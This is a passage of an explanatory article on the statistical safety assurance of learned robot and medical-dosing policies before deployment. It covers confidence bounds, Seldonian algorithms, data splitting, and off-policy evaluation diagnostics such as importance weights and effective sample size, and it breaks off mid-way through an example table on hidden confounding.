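# Safety assurance and confidence bounds for learned policies before deployment in physical systems

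## Why a learned policy needs evidence before it controls a machine or a treatment

A learned policy is a rule, trained from data instead of written by hand, that maps what a system observes to its next action. Learned policies control robot arms, walking robots and vehicles, and researchers have built them to dose drugs. Safety assurance means gathering evidence, before release, that such a policy will behave acceptably in a stated setting. Part of that evidence is statistical. Data about a policy are always limited, so a confidence bound puts a lower limit on how well the policy performs, allowing for chance in the data collected.

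*Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes engineers who have trained a new policy for opening the caps of glass vials and want to install it on a whole fleet of vial-handling robots. Suppose that the hospital laboratory running the fleet has months of records from the old policy and none from the new one. Switching on the new policy would be the most direct way to learn how well it works, but the laboratory wants evidence before doing so.

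### Policies, trajectories and values

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, define a trajectory as the ordered record of one episode: observations $s$, actions $a$ and rewards $r$ from the first step to the last. The return of a trajectory is its total reward,

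$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. The policy value $V(\pi)$ is the expected return when policy $\pi$ chooses the actions. The policy that chose the actions in the records is the behaviour policy. The new one, whose value the laboratory wants to know, is the target policy (Thomas and colleagues call it the evaluation policy).

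For the vial robot, one trajectory is one attempt to uncap one vial. The observations are camera images and fingertip forces, and the actions are movements of the gripper. Suppose the reward is 1 at the end if the cap is off and the glass is intact, and 0 otherwise. Then every return is 0 or 1, and the policy value is the probability of success.

Thomas and colleagues list automatic dosing of propofol, an anaesthetic, among the uses held back by safety concerns. Each operation is one trajectory. Every minute, the policy reads the patient's depth of anaesthesia and blood pressure and sets an infusion rate. It might earn a reward of 1 for each minute the patient spends in the target range. Without discounting, the return for a two-hour operation is then the number of minutes, out of 120, spent in that range. If anaesthetists set the doses in the records, the behaviour policy is the way they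 chose those doses.

The medical example also shows a weakness in policy value, the central quantity. A value of 114 good minutes could mean that every patient spends six minutes outside the range, or that one patient in twenty spends the whole operation outside it. An anaesthetist would not treat these two policies as equally safe. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a different survey with the same main title, likewise notes that a safety budget that caps the expected harm per episode does not cap the harm in any single episode.

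### What is different about physical systems

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on website advertisements, where a bad policy loses clicks and the company can put the old one back. A robot can injure someone or break equipment, and restoring the old software does not undo that harm. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, The Machine Record's account of a 2018 death, describes a worker who adjusted a sensor in a cell of three industrial robots and watched two full cycles run without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area and the arm came down. Nothing in the record suggests that a learned policy was involved, but the first two cycles were poor evidence of safety for any controller because neither included the condition that made the third fatal.

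Stopping the machine is not always safe. Some humanoid robots now approach 200 pounds, and a functional-safety engineer explained in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint that a two-legged robot can fall on someone nearby if it loses power. Humanoid makers said in the same article that they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by their machines, but few humanoids had worked near people by then.

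Several mishaps in 2026 involved humanoids close to the public or to staff:

- In a California hot pot restaurant, a dancing robot knocked tableware about while employees tried to hold it. An employee said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance mode, according to Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot*. The restaurant chain's explanation, in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, was that the routine was preprogrammed, the robot had not malfunctioned, and staff had moved it closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. One employee held the robot while apparently searching a phone app for its controls, as Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, describes. Nobody was hurt.
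- On June 1 a humanoid performing martial-arts moves in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the abdomen. He escaped serious harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* notes that there were no clear barriers and that nobody has established the cause. Commentators called for buffer zones at such shows, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026).
- In September a humanoid in China aimed several kicks at the engineer working with it and knocked a device out of the engineer's hands. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* places this in a laboratory test, while Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a public demonstration. Khaama Press reports no injuries and no announced cause.

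No source shows that a learned policy was at fault in any of these cases. If the restaurant's account is right, the robot followed its program correctly, but in a place where the program was no longer suitable. A safety claim therefore has to state its operating domain, meaning the conditions of place, task, people and equipment for which it holds.

Learning on hardware is also dangerous, because a reinforcement learner improves by trying actions and observing the results, and some of those actions do damage before a reliable policy emerges. The reward does not necessarily discourage such actions. Gao and colleagues cite experiments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that score safety violations separately from reward, where ordinary reinforcement learning earned high returns while breaking the safety limits.

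Physical trials are also slow. In the simulated advertising problem, Thomas and colleagues needed two million trajectories to show with 95% confidence that the new policy beat the old one. The website behind the simulator had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so collecting that much data would take days or weeks. Robot laboratories run far fewer trials. *XPolicyLab* (2026), a shared system for testing robot policies, gave each policy 180 trials, 10 on each of 18 physical tasks, and identified the cost of physical trials as what now limits progress. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) assumed a budget of 100 trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculated that estimating a single success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real runs in the worst case.

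Ten points is far too coarse for the failures that matter most. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. Most mistakes will be harmless, so the harmful ones are rarer still and harder to catch in testing. Gao and colleagues give a rule of thumb that after $n$ independent trials without a failure, the data support a failure rate below roughly $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure, more than 160 times what *XPolicyLab* ran for each policy.

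### What a 95% lower confidence bound means

The laboratory never observes the policy value itself. It observes a batch of trials, and another batch would have given a somewhat different average. A lower confidence bound is a procedure that turns a batch of data into a number $L$ such that

$$\Pr\big(L \le V(\pi)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, $L$ is a 95% lower bound. The probability refers to the data, because $L$ changes from batch to batch while the policy's true value is fixed, though unknown. If many laboratories each tested a policy this way, at most about one in twenty would get an $L$ above the true value, and no laboratory could tell from its own data whether this had happened.

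Suppose the vial robot opens 20 caps in 20 attempts. The exact formula behind the $3/n$ rule gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or 13.9%. A policy that fails 13.9% of the time completes 20 attempts without a failure with probability $0.861^{20}$, or about 5%, and a worse policy does so less often. The 95% lower bound on the success rate is therefore 86.1%, even though the robot succeeded every time.

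The bound covers only the average reward, which here measures caps and glass, so it does not establish a 95% chance that no one will be hurt. A policy could satisfy it while swinging the arm through the space where a technician's hand usually rests. Even for caps alone, a success rate of 86.1% allows about 139 failures in the next thousand vials.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that a particular policy's true success rate is above 86.1%. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how good such policies tend to be before testing, and the bound doesn't use one. If a team tests 1,000 policies that each fail 20% of the time, about 12 of them will get through 20 trials without a failure by luck. Each of those 12 gets a bound of 86.1%, which is wrong because the true success rate is 80%. The procedure is still within its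 5% error limit, since it was wrong in only about 1% of the tests, but a team that looks only at the policies that passed will be wrong every time.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the formula. The trials must be independent, and Gao and colleagues warn that a shared setup, a shared operator or one long continuous session can make them dependent. For a simple bound like this one, the laboratory must also fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping when the results look good invalidates the guarantee. Finally, the test conditions must match the conditions of use. Gao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which changes of camera viewpoint cut the simulated success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that turns images and instructions into arm movements, from 95.3% to 16.8%. A tight bound computed with the camera in its original position would have been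 correct for that position but would not have applied after the camera was moved.

### Logs, simulators and real trials

Using logged data puts nobody at new risk, and the laboratory already has the data. But logs record only the consequences of actions somebody took. If the old policy always gripped caps lightly, the logs contain nothing about what a firm grip does to the glass. Statistical methods can reweight recorded trajectories by how much more likely the new policy is to produce them than the old one (the importance weight), but they cannot reweight trajectories that never happened. Even a new policy that mostly agrees with the recorded actions can make one small deviation that leads to a situation absent from the logs. In one study that Gao and colleagues review, closeness to recorded actions correlated only weakly with real success across six versions of a robot policy (about 0.31,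 where 1 is a perfect correlation). Medical records can also omit the reason for a treatment decision. An anaesthetist may lower a dose because of something seen in the patient and never written down, and an analysis of the records will then attribute to the dose an outcome that had another cause.

A simulator lets the new policy act and face the results of its own actions thousands of times without putting anyone at risk, but it can miss anything its builders modelled badly. Gao and colleagues note that simulators' assumptions may fail for wet and transparent surfaces, and a laboratory full of glass vials has many of these. *XPolicyLab* found that policies' rankings in simulation only partly matched their rankings on real robots. If the laboratory builds its simulator from its own logs, the simulator may also inherit gaps in those logs, which would make agreement between the simulator and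 the logs weaker evidence than it appears.

Real trials include the actual friction, lighting, delays and people, but they are few and take place on particular machines. *Physical AI* points out that robots with the same model name can still differ in camera placement, fingertip wear, controller settings and firmware. Twenty trials on one robot are therefore mainly evidence about that robot. A short trial also leaves out much of what happens after a failure in daily use. The same survey observes that a policy with better task success can perform worse once deployed if recovering from its failures takes more time or more human help.

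Gao and colleagues recommend using these sources from cheapest to most expensive: logs to screen candidates, simulators to test how a policy performs when it faces the results of its own actions, and hardware for cases the cheaper tests cannot settle. That order seems right for saving money, but a dangerous behaviour absent from both the logs and the simulator will first appear in a real trial. Even the earliest real trials therefore need barriers and a guard, a separate mechanism that can override or stop the policy.

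### A statistical bound and a proof about a model

Engineers can sometimes use formal verification, which looks much stronger than sampling. It tries to prove mathematically that a policy, or the guard around it, satisfies a stated property for every situation in a defined set. If the proof succeeds, it does not leave the 5% chance of error that comes with a 95% confidence bound.

The proof, however, concerns a model of the system. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second and, in the model, its brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, or 10 centimetres. Ignoring reaction time, a guard that brakes whenever a hand comes within 10 centimetres of the arm's path provably stops the arm in time if the hand stays still. If the real brakes have worn to half their strength, the arm needs 20 centimetres to stop and can hit the hand, even though the proof is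 still valid for the model.

According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), proving more complex properties typically means giving up scalability and making stronger assumptions about the environment and the policy. "The arm never leaves this box" is a comparatively simple property, whereas "the robot always ends up with an open, unbroken vial" depends on how glass, plastic and rubber behave in contact, which is hard to model faithfully. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) reports that testing in simulation handles complicated systems better than formal proof does, but that the conclusions depend strongly on whether the sampled conditions represent the real ones.

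A statistical bound from real trials needs no model of the brakes, because if the brakes were worn during the trials, the results already include the wear. However, the bound allows some failures and covers only conditions like those of the trials. A bound from simulated runs also allows some failures, and it limits the failure rate only inside the simulator, which may not resemble the laboratory closely. For the vial robots, a sensible approach is to prove the few simple properties that protect people, such as limits on speed and force, and to measure everything else. The laboratory would still have to check the brakes, because the proofs depend on a model of them.

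## Setting the safety requirement and reserving data to test it

Before the hospital laboratory can compute a confidence bound, it has to turn "safe enough" into a claim that data could contradict. For the vial robots, the claim might be that the new policy breaks the glass in at most 1% of attempts in this laboratory, on two named types of vial, with the cameras where they are now. This claim specifies a quantity to measure (the share of attempts that break glass), a threshold (1%) and an operating domain (the laboratory, vial types and camera positions). The laboratory also has to set a permitted error probability $\delta$, say 5%, for how often its checking procedure may wrongly approve a policy.

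The threshold limits how often the robot breaks glass, while $\delta$ limits how often the procedure approves a robot that exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold requires many more test attempts than lowering $\delta$ by the same factor. If no vial breaks during testing, the laboratory needs 299 attempts to support a breakage rate below 1% with $\delta$ at 5%. Cutting the threshold to 0.1% raises that to 2,995 attempts, whereas cutting $\delta$ to 0.5% instead raises it to 528.

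A threshold can also be relative. Insulin treatment always carries some risk of low blood sugar, so a doctor might require only that a new dosing policy cause no more of it than the current one. But if the current policy is bad, one that is only slightly better will pass.

The operating domain determines whose safety the claim covers. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, tested insulin policies on data from one simulated patient at a time, because a policy that works better across a population may still make a particular patient worse. The domain also covers time. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that any guarantee from past data assumes that the process behind the data stays the same. A new supplier of vials could break that assumption.

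### Why average return is a poor measure of safety

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and have to inject it. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over years. Too much can push it dangerously low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause confusion, coma and death. For their experiment, Thomas and colleagues took a reward from earlier work that scores each minute by how far blood sugar $g$ is from a target of 108 milligrams per decilitre:

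$$r=\begin{cases}-(g-108)^2/1623 & \text{if } g<108\\ -(g-108)^2/3246 & \text{if } g\ge 108.\end{cases}$$

A day's return is the average reward over its minutes. A low reading counts twice as heavily as an equally distant high one, so the reward is already meant to discourage hypoglycaemia.

Suppose an invented policy A holds the patient's blood sugar at 130 all day, every day, which is a little high but harmless. Its return is −0.149. A second invented policy, B, holds it at 120, except that on one day in 50 it lets it fall to 40 for two hours, far below the study's hypoglycaemia threshold of 70. Its average return is −0.049. Policy B scores much better even though it puts the patient in serious danger about seven times a year.

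Counting low readings about 22 times as heavily as now would reverse the ranking, but nobody could work out that factor without already knowing how the two policies behave. A separate measure for low readings is simpler. If the doctor scores only the readings below 108, policy A gets zero and policy B does not, so a rule against increasing low blood sugar excludes B however good its other 49 days are.

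Each hazard also needs its own constraint and threshold. If the laboratory adds broken glass, spilled samples and excessive gripping force into one harm score, a policy can compensate for gripping too hard by spilling less.

### The Seldonian framework

Thomas and colleagues built a general method around such constraints. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction who predicts the future in probabilities. Ordinary machine learning searches for the policy with the best estimated score. A Seldonian algorithm must also satisfy, for every hazard $i$,

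$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta_i .$$

Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $a$ returns when given $D$, and $g_i$ is positive when a policy causes more of harm $i$ than allowed. For broken glass, $g$ is the breakage rate minus 0.01. As with a confidence bound, the probability is over random draws of the data, so the constraint limits how often the algorithm returns a policy that exceeds the limit on harm.

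The usual version works as follows.

1. The user states the constraints, giving a harm measure and a $\delta$ for each hazard. In the version for policies, the user scores each recorded trajectory by how much harm it contains, and the constraint is that the new policy must not cause more expected harm than the old one.
2. The algorithm splits the data in two. One of the 2019 algorithms puts 20% into the first part and 80% into the second.
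3. Using only the first part, it chooses a single candidate. It looks for a high predicted return, but also predicts whether the candidate will pass the coming test, because an excellent policy is no use if the remaining data are too few to support it.
4. Using only the second part, it runs the safety test. It computes an upper confidence bound on each $g_i$, by a statistical inequality, and passes the candidate only if every bound is at or below zero.
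5. It returns the candidate if it passed, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

The data is split because the algorithm picks a candidate that looks good on the first part, and some of that apparent performance is luck. The second part plays no role in the choice, so the same luck doesn't carry over. Thomas's (2015) doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describes the split ratio as a rule of thumb that could probably be improved.

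"No solution found" is a sensible result when a working policy is already in place, as it is for the vial robots, because the laboratory can keep using it. It doesn't help when someone must choose a new action. Allowing this result also means that a useless algorithm, one that never returns a policy, meets every constraint. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge both points. A Seldonian algorithm therefore has to be judged on how often it finds a solution as well as on how rarely it errs.

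*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same data split and safety test to language models, and *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) applies several harm measures, each with its own $\delta$, to agents that work with unfamiliar teammates. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained. A laboratory that buys its policy from a vendor could still run the safety test, which is valid however the policy was produced, as long as the vendor never saw the test data. But the framework provides no way to make the policy safer if it fails.

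### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and colleagues tried the framework on the calculation that sets an insulin dose before a meal:

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{blood sugar}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR}.$$

$CR$ and $CF$ differ from person to person, and a smaller value of either generally means more insulin. The patient was "adult#003" in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for early testing. Each trajectory covered one day with three meals of random size at random times.

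The researchers supposed that a doctor had proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for $CR$ and 10 to 15 for $CF$. This range included near-optimal settings, with $CR$ around 10, and dangerous ones, with $CR$ around 8.5. They drew each day's settings at random from this range. The algorithm could choose one of 27 smaller ranges, each a quarter of the size, or keep the doctor's range. The constraint was that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, must not increase, with $\delta$ at 5%. The standard method used the same estimates of return but had no constraint, and always chose the range with the highest predicted return. The researchers ran both methods 200 times on each amount of data, from five days to a year.

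The Seldonian method never returned a policy that increased low blood sugar in 200 trials at each amount of data. By the formula for failure-free trials, these results support an error rate below about 1.5% at each amount, within the permitted 5%. The standard method often returned such policies when data were scarce, even though its reward penalised low readings. The researchers give its error rate only as a plot, but they state that it fell to 5% or less at roughly 75 days of data.

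The Seldonian method began to return new policies frequently at about the same point, 75 days. It found some with only a month of data, and after about five months it found one every time. So the guarantee delayed improvement very little here. The standard method had also become fairly safe by then, but its user could not have known when that happened.

The result has limits beyond being simulated. The safety test used Student's t-test, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve, so its 5% error limit is approximate. Algorithms that rely on such assumptions are called quasi-Seldonian. The estimates also used a second, imperfect model of the patient to reduce noise. Without that model, the error rate rose but stayed well under 5%. On all ten simulated adults, with 32 trials each, the error rate also stayed well below the limit.

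The experiment also shows why each hazard needs a constraint. While the algorithm was protecting the patient from low blood sugar, the patient spent more time with high blood sugar. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "no solution found" in every trial. This was correct, because they had checked all 27 options and each one either increased the time with high blood sugar or lowered the expected return.

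Because the 2019 experiment had so few candidates, it tested them all on the same data under a stricter error limit instead of splitting the data. A later version, the Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment*, reserved half the data for the safety test. It used a different simulator and patient, ran 100 trials for each amount of data, and set $\delta$ to 5%. The Seldonian method again never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained method sometimes did with up to 100 days of data. The Seldonian method first found solutions with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days to find one in every trial. This is a favourable case, because the developers picked this patient for having less volatile blood sugar. Many of the simulator's other patients reached physically impossible values within hours under all reasonable settings.

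### High-confidence policy improvement

The 2019 framework grew out of an algorithm with a single constraint, on the return itself. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the user chooses a threshold $\rho_-$ for policy value, typically the estimated value of the current policy. The algorithm puts a fifth of the trajectories into choosing a candidate and four fifths into testing it. It returns the candidate only if the lower confidence bound on its value is at least $\rho_-$. The guarantee is that

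$$\Pr\big(\text{the algorithm returns a policy with } V(\pi)<\rho_-\big)\ \le\ \delta .$$

With little data, the search tends to pick a candidate policy that appears to perform very well on the first fifth of the data and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues limit this by mixing each candidate with the old policy. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time and the mix is half and half, the mixed policy takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time. On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, no change passed the strictest version of the test with 50 trajectories, but improvements did with 900.

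The user can say with 95% confidence that the algorithm will return either no solution or a good policy. This does not mean that a returned policy is good with 95% confidence, because a team looking only at the policies that passed can be wrong every time. In Thomas's extreme case, the user sets $\rho_-$ higher than any policy can reach, so every policy the algorithm returns is a mistake. Thomas dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" in the dissertation because it seemed to imply the stronger claim about returned policies.

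A laboratory that expects most of its candidates to be poor should therefore be more suspicious of one that passes, or set $\delta$ lower from the start.

### Testing many candidates

The guarantee covers only one test. Suppose the vial laboratory has 20 candidates, all unsafe, and tests each on its own fresh data with $\delta$ at 5%. The chance that all 20 are rejected is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. So there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes, in which case the laboratory will install an unsafe policy.

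The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 independent tests at 0.25% each, the chance of at least one wrong approval is $1-0.9975^{20}$, or 4.9%. The correction still works if the tests share data and so are not independent, because the chance of at least one wrong approval cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5%.

The correction requires more data. Supporting a claim that the breakage rate is below 1% takes 597 attempts without a failure at 0.25%, compared with 299 at 5%. Each further doubling of the number of candidates adds only about 70 attempts. The diabetes experiment applied the correction by dividing its 5% by 28, for the 27 candidates and the estimate of the old policy, which held each comparison to about 0.18%. But a neural network has millions of adjustable numbers and no short list of candidates, so it makes more sense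 to use the first part of the data to pick one candidate and then test only that one.

Testing for several hazards does not increase the chance of approving an unsafe policy if the policy has to pass every test. Suppose a candidate breaks too much glass but is otherwise harmless. It can be approved only if it passes the breakage test by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only make approval less likely. The laboratory does need a correction if it publishes a bound for each of five hazards and claims that all five are right. With five separate 95% bounds, there can be up to a 25% chance that at least one is wrong. Using 99% bounds reduces that limit to 5%.

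### Reusing the safety data after a failure

When a candidate fails, engineers naturally find out why, fix the policy and run the test again. If they reuse the same safety data, the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose the laboratory reserved 300 attempts by the old policy, and four of them ended in broken glass. The engineers study those four and retrain the policy until it avoids the exact grips used in them. The test weights each recorded attempt by how likely the new policy is to repeat it, so those four now get almost no weight and the estimated breakage rate drops to nearly zero. But the new policy may use slightly different grips that break glass just as often. If so, it will pass almost every time, however unsafe it is, and the real error probability is close to 100% instead of 5%. Thomas compares this to testing a scientific hypothesis on the same data used to form it.

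Dividing $\delta$ by the number of attempts doesn't fix this, because the engineers used the details of the test data to shape the new candidate. The correction works if they learn nothing except that the candidate failed. A team could plan for five attempts at 1% each, have someone else hold the safety data, and receive only "pass" or "fail". Otherwise it needs new safety data for each attempt, and even then the chance of at least one wrong approval over $k$ rounds can reach $k\delta$, as Thomas's dissertation shows (the 2015 paper has $2\delta$, apparently a misprint).

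The harm from reusing test data depends in practice on how much the test results influence later candidate policies. Thomas and colleagues built a version of their algorithm that improves a policy repeatedly and keeps its old test data. Earlier test results affect which policy collects the next data, so they slightly influence later candidates. The strict guarantee therefore no longer holds after the first change of policy, but wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% in all three of their test problems. This is reassuring for automated procedures in which test results have little influence on candidates, but it is weak evidence that reuse is safe when engineers revise a policy after watching videos of every failure.

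### Who chooses the constraint

None of this protects against a harm that nobody wrote down or a threshold that was too lenient. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. They also leave several questions about insulin to medical experts, such as whether a slight increase in mild low blood sugar is acceptable in return for a large reduction in high blood sugar.

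They reply that the framework requires less of the user than the alternatives do. Setting a penalty requires knowing how policies behave, as the factor of 22 showed, and ruling out dangerous settings in advance requires knowing which settings are dangerous. A user of the Seldonian framework only has to recognise harm in a record. *AI Safety*, the UMass research group's own introduction, gives the example of a medical researcher who marks the blood sugar traces that fall too low without knowing which insulin pump settings caused them.

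This is a good answer to anyone who would rather adjust penalties, but it only works for harms that appear in the records. A technician going through the vial robots' logs can mark every broken vial, but not near misses with colleagues if the logs don't record where people were.

The choice of measure also affects how much data a policy needs to pass. When Thomas and colleagues replaced their severity-weighted measure with the plain fraction of time below 70, the algorithm needed more data to find a solution, probably because most days contain few such readings. A team in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the measure its policy can pass soonest. It would be wise for someone outside the team to fix the measure, the threshold and $\delta$ before anyone sees the safety data.

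## Checking whether the logged data can answer the question

Once the hospital laboratory has fixed the measure, threshold and $\delta$, it should first check whether its logs contain enough relevant information, because the formulas for estimating a policy's value return a number even when the information is insufficient. Much of this check needs only the recorded situations and actions, not the outcomes. The laboratory should run it on the part of the data used for choosing a candidate, so that the safety data stay untouched.

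### Coverage and importance weights

Off-policy evaluation means estimating a target policy's value from data logged under another policy, called the behaviour policy. It depends on coverage, the condition that the logs contain the situations and actions the target policy would produce. The simplest method requires that, in any situation, the behaviour policy had some chance of taking each action the target policy might take (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

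Many robot controllers fail this condition. If the old vial policy always made the same movement in the same situation, every other movement had probability zero, and the logs don't cover any policy that would act differently. Companies that recommend content online often avoid this problem by choosing a small share of recommendations at random. A robot policy that adds random variation to its movements also provides coverage, at least for similar movements.

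Where coverage holds, the importance weight of a trajectory is a product with one factor per step, the logged action's probability under the target policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The probability of a whole trajectory also depends on how the glass or the patient responds to each action. The probabilities of those responses are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the laboratory doesn't need a model of the glass.

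Calculating the weights requires the behaviour probabilities, which are the probabilities that the old policy gave to the logged actions. If the old policy is software, the laboratory can compute them by running the same version on the logged observations. If the decisions were made by doctors, the probabilities have to be estimated from their recorded choices. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found the most similar situations in the records and counted how often clinicians chose each treatment in them. If clinicians chose a high dose in 30 of 100 similar situations, its estimated probability is 30%. Errors in these estimates multiply across steps, so if each probability is 10% too low, the weight after 20 steps is about eight times too large. Sun and Tang note that there is no widely accepted standard for judging such estimates.

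The weights also show how much information the logs hold about the target policy. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted trajectories that would carry about as much:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all $n$ weights are equal, the ESS is $n$. If one trajectory has nearly all the weight, the ESS is close to 1.

### A two-action example

Suppose that each trajectory has two steps, with a choice between actions A and B at each. The behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The target policy picks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Each A therefore multiplies the weight by 0.5, and each B multiplies it by 3. A typical log of 100 trajectories looks like this:

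| Actions | Trajectories | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 64 | 0.25 | 16% |
| One A, one B | 32 | 1.5 | 48% |
| B, B | 4 | 9 | 36% |

The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 400, so the effective sample size is $100^2/400$, or 25. Four trajectories have more than a third of the weight. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a different result in one of those four would change the estimated success rate by nine percentage points.

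### The exponential cost of long horizons

In this example, each step halves the effective sample size. Ten steps divide it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, so 100,000 ten-step trajectories have an effective sample size of about 98.

Even that figure may come out too high in practice. Most of the sum of squared weights comes from trajectories with nine or ten Bs, which the behaviour policy produces about four times in a million. A log of 100,000 trajectories has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing none of them, and its computed effective sample size will then be around 340. A low effective sample size is therefore a reliable warning, but a higher one does not prove good coverage, because the formula cannot count trajectories missing from the log.

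Jiang and Xie give the general form of the problem. If no action is more than $C$ times as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy, the number of trajectories that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C^T$ for $T$ steps. In the example $C$ is 3, so this number triples with each step. That is more pessimistic than the actual halving, but both are exponential. The required number stays manageable only if $C$ gets closer to 1 as trajectories get longer.

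Robots make many decisions in a short time. Suppose a robot issues 100 commands in one attempt to open a vial, each drawn from a bell curve around the old policy's preferred movement. If the new policy shifts every command by a tenth of that curve's standard deviation, the effective sample size falls by a factor of about 2.7, compared with about 70 billion for a shift of half a standard deviation.

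This problem comes from weighting whole trajectories, and other methods can sometimes avoid it. In the two-action example, 100,000 ten-step trajectories contain about 200,000 uses of B. If the situation never changes and each reward depends only on the latest action, that is plenty for estimating B's average reward. Methods that learn the value of each action in each situation, such as fitted Q-evaluation, need data that covers situations and actions rather than entire sequences. But they usually assume that the recorded situation contains everything relevant from the past, which is doubtful for a patient.

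### Diagnostics from a study of sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that picks one of 25 combinations of these two treatments every four hours. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight options, and a separate network trained on patients' outcomes picks one. The researchers tested the policy on the records of 500 intensive-care patients held out from training, averaging about ten decisions each.

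The researchers estimated the policy's value at 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians, on a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival). The 95% interval for the difference was 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two thirds of the total weight. The researchers also capped the probability ratio at each step at 20 in either direction, and 47% of the ratios hit that cap.

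The interval is narrow partly because the estimate combines the weights with a learned model of patients' outcomes, and the interval is calculated with that model held fixed. The model alone put the policy's advantage at about 0.12, and the rest of the 0.214 comes from a correction that uses the very uneven weights. The same method estimated the value of a policy that treats at random as −1.498, which is impossible on this scale. It is unclear from the records whether the policy would help patients. Pei and colleagues report these problems and call for a prospective study before any clinical use.

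A more cautious policy might also have failed. The researchers trained another network only to imitate clinicians, and its effective sample size was 2.46. Its choices differed slightly from the estimated clinician probabilities at each step, and these differences multiplied across steps. The model that estimated those probabilities had an effective sample size of 500, the maximum, but only because the method compared it with itself, so that figure does not measure how well the model matches real clinicians.

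A low effective sample size is especially dangerous when a team compares many candidate policies. Sun and Tang scored survival as 100 and death as 0, and the clinicians' average was about 94. The candidates' estimates were close to 100 where the effective sample size was small and declined as it rose. A team that picked the highest estimate would tend to pick a policy with very little evidence behind it. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size, which they had to choose by hand.

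### Causes missing from the records

Good coverage doesn't help if the records omit something that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This is hidden confounding. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, but half of them look gravely ill to the doctor at the bedside, who doesn't write this down. The doctor gives a drug more often to those patients, and the drug lowers everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points:

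| | Looks gravely ill (500 patients) | Does not (500 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who receive the drug | 80% | 20% |
| Death rate with the drug | 40% | 10% |
| Death rate without it | 50% | 20% |

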